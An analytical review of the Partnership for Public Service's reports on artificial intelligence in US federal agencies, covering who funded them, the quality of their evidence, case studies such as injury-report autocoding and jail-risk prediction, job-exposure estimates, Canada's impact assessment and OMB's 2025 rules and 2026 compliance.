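# The Partnership for Public Service's research on AI in the US federal government

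## The Partnership and how its AI reports are made

The Partnership for Public Service is a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington, D.C., that works to improve how the US federal government recruits, trains and manages its workforce. Since January 2018 it has published reports, briefs and a survey on artificial intelligence in federal agencies. They are written for senior officials who have to decide whether AI suits a task, who will run it and how to keep it from doing harm. Most are based on interviews and group discussions, and technology companies co-wrote or funded most of them.

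Research is one part of the Partnership's work. In *Launching the AI Center for Government*, a March 2025 statement, it said it had spent 24 years maintaining networks of senior executives, educating Congress on management and workforce problems, publishing research and training government leaders. It also lobbies for changes to civil service law, awards medals to outstanding public servants and publishes the Best Places to Work in the Federal Government rankings. It backs no party, but it takes sides on how presidents run the civil service. On January 20, 2026, it accused the Trump administration of "arbitrarily slashing the federal workforce." In an AI brief published five days earlier, it had blamed the same cuts for part of the shortage of technical staff.

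The Partnership for Public Service first took up AI as a workforce question. In the preface to its *The Future Has Begun* (January 2018), Partnership president Max Stier and Daniel Chenok, who directs the IBM Center for The Business of Government (IBM's research program on public management), argued that AI would change how public servants do their jobs and that government leaders would help steer the technology. The introduction cited figures from two companies that sell to federal agencies. ServiceNow, which makes software for automating office work, had found that 77% of federal managers expected their agencies to need more AI over the next five years. Deloitte, the consulting firm, had estimated that AI could save government up to 1.2 billion work hours and $41.1 billion a year.

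The Partnership soon began teaching the subject too. Its timeline of AI work, *The AI Center for Government*, dates the first course for senior executives to 2019. The 140 people who enrolled in fall 2024 together oversaw $215 billion of the federal budget and more than 27,000 employees. The course opened to state and local officials in 2025. In March of that year, the Partnership formally launched the AI Center for Government, which now brings together its training, programs for early-career technologists, events and research.

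### The publications

The Partnership published its first three AI reports with the IBM Center. *The Future Has Begun* came first, followed by *More Than Meets AI* (2019), on how AI would change federal jobs, and *More Than Meets AI Part II* (2019), on risk and trust. Microsoft, the next partner, issued *Into the Storm* (2020), on disaster resilience in California, jointly with the Partnership, and then *In the Public AI*, a brief on public services by Byers (2022). Microsoft also paid for the survey that Gould and Freeman (2024) reported in *Insights on the use of AI across government*. The Partnership worked with Inclusive Abundance, an advocacy nonprofit, on *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026).

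| Date | Publication | Co-author, partner or funder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | *The Future Has Begun* | IBM Center | Interviews with 14 people; four case studies |
| February 2019 | *More Than Meets AI* | IBM Center | Two roundtables and interviews, 43 people in all; an estimate from federal job data |
| July 2019 | *More Than Meets AI Part II* | IBM Center | Roundtables and interviews; a case study of Canada |
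| July 2020 | *Into the Storm* | Microsoft | Examples of programs in California |
| December 2022 | *In the Public AI* | Microsoft | Interviews with experts |
| July 2024 | *Insights on the use of AI across government* | Microsoft (funder) | Survey of the Partnership's own executive network |
| January 2026 | *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation* | Inclusive Abundance | Conversations with House and Senate staff |

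Two broader technology publications, *Cracking the Code* (2020) and the *TechPolicy Primer* (2024), are also partly about AI. The Partnership has also commented on draft federal AI rules and written to congressional committees. Its list of reports through April 22, 2026, includes no AI report after the one in January. Since then, the AI Center has turned to lighter formats, such as *AI Use Case Showcase*, a February 2026 webinar with speakers from federal, state and local government.

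### The federal rules

In December 2020, Executive Order 13960 directed federal agencies to keep an inventory of their current and planned unclassified, nonsensitive uses of AI. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) describes this history and comes from GAO, the office that audits agencies for Congress. Each entry in an inventory is a use case, meaning a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its work. For example, a tool that codes injury reports would be one use case, and a chatbot that answers questions about student aid would be another. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories.

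The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules for agencies' use of AI, added requirements on governance and risk in March 2024 with a memo known as M-24-10. In April 2025 it replaced them with M-25-21. The new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB's director, Vought (2025), kept the annual public inventory and defined a category called high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test such AI before deployment and assess its impact, among other safeguards. They had until April 2026 to document that they were doing so, and they must stop using any tool that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement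 that would raise risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt once that officer certifies them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues that agencies' greater discretion under the new memo makes consistent implementation harder.

### Who supplied the evidence

For *The Future Has Begun*, the Partnership and the IBM Center interviewed 14 people from 10 organizations between June and October 2017, all of them in charge of AI research, application or development. They chose the four case studies to cover a variety of government activities, but also for the availability of information. Choosing by availability favors successful projects, because managers whose projects are going well have more reason to talk about them. The acknowledgments name 13 of the interviewees, four of them from a single county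 government in Kansas. One case study covered the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which had begun to use AI to code reports of workplace injuries. The named sources there were an economist on the project and a former senior official, and the list includes nobody whose coding work the software took over.

*More Than Meets AI* drew on a wider group, with 31 people at two roundtables in 2018 and 12 more in interviews. The group included agency technologists, personnel officials from the Defense and Homeland Security departments, congressional aides and a research director at Google. Three people from the 2018 list took part again. No federal employee union took part, although the subject was the future of federal employees' work. The July 2019 report followed the same model. Route Fifty's *How can AI help government improve?* (2018), an article with three IBM contributors, announced a series of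 four roundtables to inform the two 2019 reports.

The 2024 survey is less systematic than the word "survey" suggests. Gould and Freeman surveyed members of the Partnership's own network of federal executives, who worked in 19 agencies and 18 career fields (the AI Center's timeline has eight). They didn't report the number of respondents, the response rate or any percentages. They wrote about the "most frequent" challenges and what "many" leaders believe, but readers can't tell whether "many" means a dozen people or a few hundred. The Partnership also teaches AI to executives, and its own course was among the resources the respondents recommended.

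In its 2026 brief, the Partnership for Public Service cited conversations with House and Senate staff during 2025 and reported that both parties saw a need for Congress to act. It did not publish how many staff it spoke to, which committees they worked for or what it asked them.

Interviews like these are still useful for finding obstacles, because a single good account is enough to identify one. For example, the Air Force's chief technology officer explained that a system for answering questions about purchasing rules first needed a huge upload of regulations, guides and past contracts. Other agencies learned from this about a requirement they might have missed.

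GAO also asked officials what was holding them back, and it counted the answers, which gives some idea of how common an obstacle is. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies it selected said that existing federal policy, such as privacy rules, could get in the way of generative AI. The 12 were not a random sample, since GAO chose agencies that had already reported using generative AI, but the reader knows how many agencies the count covers. GAO measured AI use from the inventories, and found 571 use cases in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024 at the 11 selected agencies that file them. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, from the think tank Brookings, drew on three years of inventories and on federal jobs data. The Partnership could not have used inventories for its first reports, because they did not yet exist, but it could have by 2024.

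Interviews and counts of use cases cannot establish whether the AI worked. That requires a comparison with results before the AI was introduced or without it, preferably made by someone who did not build the system. In its 2018 report, the Partnership acknowledged that its cases were "works in progress, not end results." The performance figures it does give come largely from the agencies and universities behind the projects.

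### Who paid

IBM helped produce the early reports, and three of its employees sat on the 2018 project team. One of them, Claude Yusti, led federal "cognitive solutions" at the company's consulting arm, and by 2019 Yusti's title referred to Watson, IBM's line of AI products. The Air Force purchasing system was one of the four cases in *The Future Has Begun*, and a footnote disclosed that both of the small businesses working on it used Watson. It was the only case without results, since the Air Force was still loading documents and hoped to release the system later that year. The text nonetheless suggested that a successful pilot would give other agencies an approach to emulate. The disclosure was proper, but a reader who skipped the footnotes would not have known that a co-author's company stood to gain.

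Microsoft's support has lasted longer, from the 2020 report through the 2024 survey to the AI Center. *Building AI leadership with the AI Center for Government* credits Microsoft and Google.org with "founding support" for the center. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, gave $10 million. The Partnership's blog dates the announcement to October 16, 2024, when the center was still going to be called the Center for Federal AI. Executives from both companies' public-sector businesses spoke at the launch, according to Route Fifty's *Partnership for Public Service launches AI Center for Government*. Karen Dahut, who heads Google's public-sector business, said AI could give "every mission owner a superpower."

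The Partnership's 2018 report says that a diverse group of donors ensures that "no single person, entity or industry can unduly influence" its body of research, and that the Partnership retains editorial control. This may well be true of its research as a whole, but it is much less convincing for AI, where IBM or Microsoft co-wrote or funded six of the seven publications in the table. The two companies compete, which offers some protection against a report that favors one firm's product, but both gain when agencies buy more AI. Adding Google as a donor does not change that. The 2026 brief is the exception, although Inclusive Abundance also promotes AI in government, along with research on how to understand and control AI systems.

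The Partnership also discloses its funding unevenly. The individual reports name their partners, and the survey post states that Microsoft funded the survey. But the AI Center's timeline credits every report to the Partnership alone, so visitors have to open the older reports to learn that IBM or Microsoft was involved.

There is also evidence that the sponsors did not dictate the text. In the brief issued with Microsoft, Byers told agency leaders to consider solutions without AI, warned that AI might be the wrong tool for judging whether an applicant will commit benefits fraud, and quoted an expert on the need to check vendors' claims independently. Microsoft would probably have cut some of this if it had controlled the text. The sponsors' money seems more likely to have influenced which questions the reports covered. The reports spend far more space on how agencies should adopt AI than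 on whether they should, and Stier and Chenok began the February 2019 report from the belief that AI's opportunities "far outweigh the challenges." The Partnership also has its own stake, because it trains officials in AI and in 2026 asked Congress to make agencies offer such training to nontechnical leaders.

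## Choosing a use for AI and estimating which jobs it affects

*The Future Has Begun* ends with six steps for agencies that are new to AI, and only the first is about whether to use it. The Partnership for Public Service told agencies to discuss what role AI could play in their work, which tasks it could make easier and what outcomes they expected from it. It warned that AI does not suit every problem, but gave no test for identifying suitable tasks. In 2025, it advised agencies to start an AI project from a defined problem.

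The other five steps are about preparation. They include budgeting upfront for experts, technology and staff time, and starting with a small pilot to catch errors early. In the report's case study on wildlife patrols, for example, researchers at the University of Southern California built software to plan rangers' routes. In early tests, it sent rangers in straight lines across rivers and hills. The team corrected this only after trying the routes on the ground in Uganda and Malaysia.

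The fourth step is to fix the data, which agencies often hold separately and in incompatible forms. The Partnership suggested government-wide data standards, like those a 2014 law set for federal spending. Finally, agencies should build up their own AI expertise and work with universities, partly because the Partnership expected a shortage of AI experts in government. The two 2020 reports, *Cracking the Code* and *Into the Storm*, covered some of the same topics.

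### Coding injury reports

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had a task that suited AI very well. Each year it surveys about 200,000 businesses on workplace injuries and illnesses and receives about 300,000 short written accounts. Staff used to read each account and assign codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event and the source. For example, a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet gym floor and fractured an arm would get the codes for janitor, fracture, arm, fall and floor. According to the Partnership for Public Service, this took about 25,000 hours a year. That is about five minutes per account, or the work of about 12 full-time employees, not including time spent checking the codes.

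The software learned from accounts that staff had already coded. Measure, the economist who led the project, explains in the slides *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* that the software gives each code it assigns a probability of being correct. The bureau uses the computer's code if that probability is above a set threshold, and otherwise a person assigns one. To find the best threshold, the bureau tried every level and compared the resulting codes with those a panel of experts had given to a sample of 1,000 accounts.

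The bureau used the same sample to compare the computer with its manual process, and the computer did better on all five types of code. The table combines those results with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, which shows the share of codes the software assigned each year.

| Type of code | Computer accuracy | Manual accuracy | Automated, 2014 | Automated, 2016 | Automated, 2023 |
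|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 74.3% | 68.3% | 26% | 75% | 89% |
| Nature of injury | 88.2% | 82.0% | 0% | 70% | 72% |
| Part of body | 87.4% | 84.6% | 0% | 68% | 82% |
| Event | 61.7% | 52.2% | 0% | 14% | 81% |
| Source | 65.8% | 62.7% | 0% | 25% | 84% |

The Partnership reports that computers assigned 5% of codes in the first year and nearly 50% by the 2016 survey. These figures match that account, since the software's average share across the five types of code was about 5% in 2014 and 50% in 2016. In 2014 it coded only occupations, and only the easy ones, such as "RN" for a registered nurse. The Partnership expected the bureau to save hundreds or even thousands of hours. Half of 25,000 hours would be 12,500, but the real saving by 2016 was probably smaller because the software started with the codes that were quickest to assign.

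Progress since then has been uneven. Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* put the automated share at roughly 85% in May 2019. The bureau's final figures for the 2018 survey average 81%. The share fell to about 65% in the 2020 survey and was back at 82% in 2023. The bureau's table gives no reason for the drop, but the pandemic probably contributed, since the older accounts used to train the software included no COVID-19 cases. In slides written before the pandemic, Measure had recommended keeping people involved and continually rechecking a sample of cases because something unexpected might happen.

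The bureau also replaced the first version of the software, which struggled with context, such as the difference between a man falling on a car and a car falling on a man. It switched to neural networks in 2018 and then, in 2021, to a model that had already learned from a large body of general text (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). Oh also reports that two experts coding the same account agree only about 70% of the time, so some of the computer's "errors" are cases on which experts would disagree.

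The bureau had already paid for the most expensive part of the project, years of accounts that its staff had coded by hand. Measure told Nextgov that the team used free software and trained its first systems in a few weeks, and that Measure had learned the techniques from online courses. An agency without hand-coded accounts would have to create them, so the Partnership's warning about upfront investment still applies. Measure also said that the staff now had more time to follow up with companies and review codes. The Partnership had predicted this, and credited the bureau's leaders with explaining the change to worried employees and training them in how the software worked.

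### Predicting who will return to jail

Johnson County, Kansas, had a harder problem, because accurately predicting that someone will go to jail does not by itself keep that person out. The county wanted to offer mental health services to people at high risk of going to jail, and could reach about 200 a year. In *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions*, Salomon, Bauman and colleagues (2017) combined the county's jail, ambulance and mental health records and built a model to rank people by risk. They trained it on data from earlier years and tested it on data from 2015. Of the 200 people it ranked highest, 102 went to jail that year.

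The Partnership for Public Service called this "500 percent more accurate" than choosing people at random, slightly inflating the original study's "nearly 500%". Both figures are too high. Bauman (2017) reports in *Connecting the Dots for Better Outcomes*, a blog post about the same project, that about 10% of the 4,100 people in the group went to jail in the test year, so a random 200 would have included about 20 of them. The model found about five times as many, which is 400% more.

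Random selection is a weak comparison because no caseworker would choose people that way. The Partnership also reported that the model was 25% more accurate than caseworkers using one or two facts about a person. Salomon and colleagues simulated these caseworkers with two simple rules rather than testing real ones. The first rule selected people who had been in jail in the past year, and 80 of its 200 choices (40%) were correct. The second also used the average time between a person's contacts with public services, and 84 of its choices (42%) were correct. The model, which used 252 pieces of information, correctly identified 18 to 22 more people than these rules, which a caseworker could apply from memory.

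The model's advantage may still be worth having. The 102 people it picked spent 6,762 days in jail in 2015, 37% to 47% more than the people the simple rules picked, so it was better at finding those who faced long stays. But it also costs more to build and maintain. Salomon and colleagues recommended that governments check how well simple rules perform before choosing machine learning. This is probably the most useful lesson in the case, but the Partnership's six steps leave it out.

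The county later tested the outreach in a randomized trial, which Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*. The trial enrolled people from May 2019 to January 2020, drawing on about 8,000 county residents who had been in jail in the previous three years and had some history of mental health needs. The researchers randomly assigned people to outreach or a control group, and each month they gave the county's crisis team 100 names: 40 at high risk, 40 at medium and 20 at low. The team did not know who was in which group. It tried to contact each person by phone and then at home, or by mail once the pandemic began.

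In a test on past data, 82 of the 100 people an updated model ranked as highest-risk went back to jail within a year. That was 12% better than ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year, which would have found about 73. In the trial, 51% of the high-risk control group returned to jail.

The effect of the outreach is much less certain. Among high-risk people, it raised use of the county's mental health services by 10.8 percentage points, from 16%, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. The share who returned to jail fell by 3.7 points, but a difference at least that large would occur about 41% of the time if outreach had no effect. Days in jail fell by 11.8 from an average of 44.1, which is stronger evidence but still inconclusive (p=0.08). For people at medium and low risk, the effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent.

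The trial was small, and the pandemic hampered it by cutting the county's jail bookings by about 40%. The paper gives the size of the high-risk group as 1,009 people in one place and 508 in another, and its reported margins of error fit the smaller number. The researchers did not compare people chosen by the model with people chosen by a simple rule, so the trial tested the outreach, and the case for using AI to target it still rests on finding about nine more people in every hundred. Among people who later returned to jail, the model was also more likely to select white people than others, the kind of bias the Partnership discussed in its report on risk.

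According to Policy Research Associates, Johnson County has since begun a pilot that uses the same approach to find people at risk of overdose or suicide. The organization also mentions a 23% fall in repeat offending, but this seems to refer to a separate program, in which staff follow up with people whose answers to a jail questionnaire suggest a serious mental illness.

### Answering questions about purchasing rules

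The Air Force wanted software that could tell contract officers and companies which purchasing rules applied to them. The Air Force had no set of past questions and answers like the bureau's coded accounts. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported that after the contractors fed in the documents, people would have to train the system by asking it about 5,000 questions.

The project, called AQ Prime, ran late. Defense Daily's *Air Force Developing Artificial Intelligence-Driven Contracting Officer* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Artificial Intelligence Acquisition Helper* both reported an official's promise of a test version by the end of 2016. When the Partnership's report came out, the Air Force hoped to launch it later in 2018. There seems to be no public account of a launch or cancellation, so the pilot probably ended without an announcement.

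The idea survived in Tradewinds' *AI Acquisition Assistant*, a later chatbot from a Defense Department program for buying AI. The chatbot draws on many of the same regulations and guides. Its developers found that it answered general questions about the rules better than questions about particular situations. This is a serious limitation because a contract officer usually needs to know what to do about a particular purchase. More recently, according to the U.S. Army's *Game On*, Army and Air Force contracting staff have tried generative AI on narrower tasks, such as drafting routine documents and tracking which contracts are ready to close.

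### Counting the jobs

In its February 2019 report *More Than Meets AI*, the Partnership for Public Service tried to estimate how many federal employees work in jobs that AI could change. It started from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University rated 702 occupations from 0 to 1 by how likely it was that computers could take them over. Supervisors of mechanics, for example, scored 0.003, and mathematical technicians scored 0.99.

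The Partnership kept only the occupations rated 0.9 or higher, then matched them to occupations in the federal government. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gives each type of federal job a four-digit code, known as an occupational series, and a table from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission links these codes to the six-digit ones that Frey and Osborne used. For instance, "telephone operators" in their study corresponds to the federal series "telephone operating." The Partnership used only direct matches like this one and dropped any match to a broader group of occupations. Two outside experts reviewed the method, and the Partnership then used OPM's employment data for fiscal 2017 to count the people in each series.

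The result was more than 80 occupations with over 130,000 employees, including tax examiners, food inspectors and crane operators. That is about 6% of the roughly two million federal civilian employees. The Partnership listed the ten agencies with the largest shares of their workforce affected. The table below shows the six with the most affected employees. Its last column divides that number by the share to give the workforce size the Partnership must have assumed.

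| Agency | Employees in affected occupations | Share of workforce | Implied workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | 28,664 | 36% | about 80,000 |
| Defense | 16,183 | 17% | about 95,000 |
| Transportation | 5,273 | 9% | about 59,000 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 975 | 22% | about 4,400 |
| Housing and Urban Development | 670 | 8% | about 8,400 |
| Government Publishing Office | 490 | 28% | about 1,750 |

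The Defense figure cannot be right for the whole department, which employs several hundred thousand civilians. OPM's data list the Army, Navy and Air Force as separate agencies, so the row probably covers only the rest of the department. The Partnership did not explain this, so a reader could easily conclude that AI would affect one in six of the Pentagon's civilian employees.

Ranking agencies by the share of their workforce affected also obscures where most of the affected employees work. The ten agencies on the Partnership's list account for 52,541 affected employees, or about 40% of the total. The other 60% work in agencies where the affected occupations make up a smaller part of the workforce. The list includes the Merit Systems Protection Board, which has only 38 affected employees.

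A bigger problem is that the method rates whole occupations, while AI usually takes over particular tasks. Chuck Howell of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, told the Partnership that he expected the main effect to be on "the tasks within a job." The same report cites a Deloitte estimate that documentation and other administrative work take up to 30% of federal employees' time. Across two million people, that is equivalent to the work of up to 600,000 full-time employees. AI could not do all of it, but the comparison suggests that 130,000 is a poor guide to how many people's work will change. Physicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, are not in an occupation that computers are likely to take over, but they could gain a great deal from AI because, according to the department, they spend two hours on administration for every hour with patients.

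The method can also overcount, because the Partnership counted everyone in an occupation that scored 0.9 or higher, even those whose particular duties would be hard to automate. It counted nobody in occupations that scored even slightly lower. It also dropped high-scoring occupations that had no direct match, which lowered the total, but it did not say how many.

The Partnership described these jobs as likely to see a "near-term impact," but its method does not estimate when. It acknowledged that experts' predictions ranged from a few years to several decades. It also gave a useful precedent for office technology eliminating a large share of one kind of job, though over about 30 years. As desktop computers and other technology spread, clerical jobs fell from 19% of full-time federal employment in 1985 to 4.3% of the workforce in 2017.

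The ratings are also old. Frey and Osborne published them nine years before ChatGPT, when few people expected software to draft a memo or summarize a regulation on request. An agency that wanted a current estimate would need to start from newer ratings, preferably of tasks, and check them against what its employees do. The 2019 method can also miss work like injury coding. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had already automated most of this work, which once took 25,000 hours a year, but the Labor Department, which includes the bureau, is not among the ten agencies on the Partnership's list.

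## Managing the risks of AI and keeping public trust

AI can harm the people an agency serves as well as change the work of its staff. A wrong prediction can cause someone to lose a benefit, and that person may never learn why. The Partnership for Public Service and the IBM Center discussed these harms in *More Than Meets AI Part II* in July 2019, after four roundtables and interviews with 68 people in all. They cited a 2018 survey of more than 2,500 Americans in which 59% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, most of all about losing jobs to it.

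The Partnership wanted agencies to keep adopting AI while they dealt with its risks. Joshua Marcuse, who directed the Defense Department's innovation board, told the Partnership that moving too slowly was usually more dangerous than letting a few projects fail. That is reasonable for software that codes injury reports, where staff can correct mistakes later, but it is a poor guide for a tool that decides who gets food assistance, because its failures harm the applicants while the agency gains from the speed.

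### Five risks

The report begins with bias. A model trained on data that cover some people badly will make more mistakes about them. For example, a company in Toronto built software to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech, but trained it only on native English speakers with the local dialect. The software treated the pronunciation of people who had learned English later as a sign of disease. The Partnership for Public Service advised agencies to employ people who can analyze data and notice when results look wrong. This may not be enough, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot easily spot a pattern. Comparing error rates between groups would work better. In Toronto, it would have shown a high rate of false alarms among healthy people whose first language was not English.

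Attackers can slip false records into an AI tool's training data to change its results, or extract personal information from that data. The report suggested assigning people to watch for attacks, having employees attack the system themselves, and sharing lessons with other governments. Jason Matheny, then head of a security research center at Georgetown University, said that "the science of measuring AI security doesn't exist," so an agency learns less when its employees' attacks fail than when they succeed.

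The section on transparency describes how Houston's school district used a private company's software between 2011 and 2015 to score teachers and, in some cases, to decide whose contracts to end. The company would not reveal its formula. The teachers' union sued, and the district agreed to stop using the software. The Partnership for Public Service pointed to research on AI that can explain its results, and to a 1970s law under which lenders that refuse someone credit must usually give the reasons in writing within 30 days. This would be a good standard for agencies too. Their staff would need to be able to give a rejected applicant a specific reason that the applicant could check and dispute.

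Employees also need to understand the tools they use, or they may follow bad recommendations and be unable to explain them to the public. The report recommends extensive, ongoing training in technical and data skills, and suggests starting with something as small as key AI terms. An agency could test whether the training worked by planting known errors in a tool's output and counting how many the staff caught, which would be more informative than counting how many people attended.

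The last risk comes from federal budget and procurement rules. Most agencies start budgeting two years ahead and usually buy finished products, while AI tools keep changing as they receive new data. An agency can therefore end up with an outdated tool or pay in full for one that never works. The Partnership for Public Service recommended "try before you buy" purchases and staged contracts, in which an agency tests a pilot before it pays for the whole system. These only help if the agency is willing to stop when a pilot misses its targets.

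### Canada's impact assessment

The report's model for managing these risks was Canada, which in April 2019 began requiring departments to assess automated systems that help make decisions about public services. A department fills in a questionnaire about the system it plans to use. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The score depends on factors such as the system's design, algorithm and data, the type of decision and the likely impact.

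The score puts the system at one of four levels. At the lowest, any effects are brief and reversible, and at the highest they may be irreversible and perpetual. The level then determines the safeguards:

- At the lowest level, software may make the decision without a person, but officials must be able to explain how it reached its conclusions.
- From level 2 upward, the system needs a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At levels 2 and 3, the department must consult at least one expert.
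- For high-impact programs, a person must make the final decision, staff need repeated training and the department must publish a description of how the tool works.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires every department to publish the result of its assessment of an automated decision system before the system goes into production. The department must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

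Marc Brouillard, the Canadian government's chief technology officer, told the Partnership that deciding whether to provide clearly needed care to a veteran, such as a gunner with bad hearing, is an example of a low-impact decision. Suppose the veterans' department wants software to approve these claims automatically. The department completes the questionnaire and publishes the result. If the score puts the software at level 1, no peer review is necessary. The department can let the software approve claims on its own and explain the process on its website, perhaps in a list of common questions.

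If the department also wanted the software to reject claims, a wrong rejection could leave a veteran without treatment for months, so the answers about impact would change and the score would probably rise. At level 2 the department would need an outside opinion, and at a high enough level an official would have to make each final decision. Canada's method is useful because it rates what a department does with the software, which might be identical in both cases.

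It also has weaknesses. Departments answer the questions about their own projects, so they have a reason to play down the risks, although publishing the results lets outsiders object. In 2019, programs in defense, national security and law enforcement were exempt. The government has changed the criteria and the scoring since then (Kaye, 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*), so scores from different years may not be comparable.

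Canada took other steps that the Partnership for Public Service thought worth copying. The Canadian government drew up a list of more than 70 qualified AI suppliers, which had to describe how they handled ethical questions, and started a digital academy for public servants. It also gave itself the right to inspect and test a company's proprietary system for an audit, an investigation or a court case, whereas Houston's teachers had no such access to the formula used to score them.

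### Questions for nontechnical leaders

Canada's questionnaire is for a system that a department already plans to use. Byers's *In the Public AI* covers the earlier decision about whether to use AI at all, and is written for program managers, lawyers and purchasing staff rather than data scientists. The Partnership for Public Service published two companion guides in 2023. *An Overview of How Governments Can Apply Responsible Principles to Artificial Intelligence* briefly summarizes the advice, and *Artificial Intelligence for Public Service Delivery* turns it into questions and adds two practice cases.

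One of these cases concerns an agency that helps low-income families. More than half of its applications arrive on paper, and staff must check that each five-page form is complete before deciding the claim. The agency's leader is considering using AI for that check.

Before buying or building anything, the leader should ask what problem the AI would solve and whether something else would solve it better. Here, a shorter form might save as much time. The leader should also seek the views of the employees who check the forms and a full range of the families who apply. Finally, the leader should ask whether the agency has suitable past applications, how it collected them and whether they represent everyone who applies. If few of the old forms came from people with poor handwriting, for example, the software might wrongly mark those people's forms as incomplete.

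If the agency goes ahead, it should decide how to measure success before it chooses a product. The measures should cover accuracy, security and whether the tool works equally well for different groups. The leader should find out whether another agency already has a similar tool, and whether the purchasing staff can judge what vendors offer. An agency that builds its own tool needs data scientists instead.

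Before using the tool, the agency should check that the training data resemble the forms it will receive. It should also tell applicants about the AI and give them a way to contest its results. The guide recommends measuring each part of the process as well as the whole, because software that reads every form correctly won't help families if the forms then wait in another queue.

Once the tool is in routine use, the agency should audit its input data and results, and let outside experts do the same where practical. It should also have a plan for retiring the tool. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, asked Byers whether the people who raise concerns "have enough authority in the matter." Whether they do is probably the most important governance question, because an audit achieves little if nobody can act on it.

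The guide's main weakness is that it sets no minimum standard for the answers to its questions. A leader could answer every question honestly, find that the data are poor and still go ahead. The Partnership also held a working session in 2023 on enterprise risk management, or managing all of an organization's risks together. The session used frameworks from GAO and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

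### What became binding

OMB has since turned much of this advice into rules, but only for high-impact AI. In M-25-21, Vought set out seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The table compares them with the Partnership's advice.

| The Partnership's advice | OMB's rule for high-impact AI | Status |
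|---|---|---|
| Consider solutions without AI | The impact assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing process | Partly binding |
| Check the data for bias | The assessment must cover data quality and plans to prevent harms such as unlawful discrimination | Binding |
| Check vendors' claims independently | The agency must test the tool, even without access to its code | Binding |
| Train employees | Operators need periodic training specific to the tool | Binding for operators |
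| Let people contest decisions | People must have a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Binding, with room for exceptions |
| Let outside experts audit the tool | Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment | Outside audits voluntary |
| Tell people how AI is used | None of the seven practices requires telling a person that AI contributed to a decision | Individual notice voluntary |
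| Use trials and staged contracts | None of the seven practices covers this | Voluntary under this memo |

OMB also requires a named official to sign the impact assessment and accept the risk. This improves on the Partnership's guides, which do not ask for it, because it makes someone answerable if the tool fails. But Vought states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a person who is denied an appeal would need to rely on some other law.

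The American system has one threshold where Canada has four levels, so it matters a great deal whether a tool counts as high-impact. The paper-application checker probably would if the agency automatically returned every form the software marked as incomplete. If employees checked each of those forms, the agency could argue that the software was not a principal basis for any decision, and that none of the seven practices applied.

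### Compliance in 2026

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies shortly after the April 3, 2026, deadline for these safeguards and found very uneven progress (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do among the agencies whose numbers FedScoop reported. It filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and retired four others or moved them back to development. The Labor Department, which had one high-impact use, reported that it complied. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for either of its remaining high-impact uses.

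Other agencies reclassified some of their AI systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the requirements. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, since general office software is rarely the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. But they also show how easily an agency can avoid the rules by changing a single classification.

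The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. This gap is the most worrying because Homeland Security's high-impact tools include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by matching their photographs against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

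Even the good results are mostly agencies' descriptions of their own work. A completed inventory field shows that an agency reported a test, but not that the test was any good.

### Trust in government and in its AI

The Partnership for Public Service has polled the public on trust in the federal government since 2021. Its *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* (2025) reports that the share of people who trusted the government rose from 23% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from a survey of 800 adults between March 31 and April 6, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

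Most of the increase came from Republicans after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Their trust rose from 10% to 42%, while trust among Democrats fell from 39% to 31%. Trust among independents hardly changed, rising from 19% to 20%.

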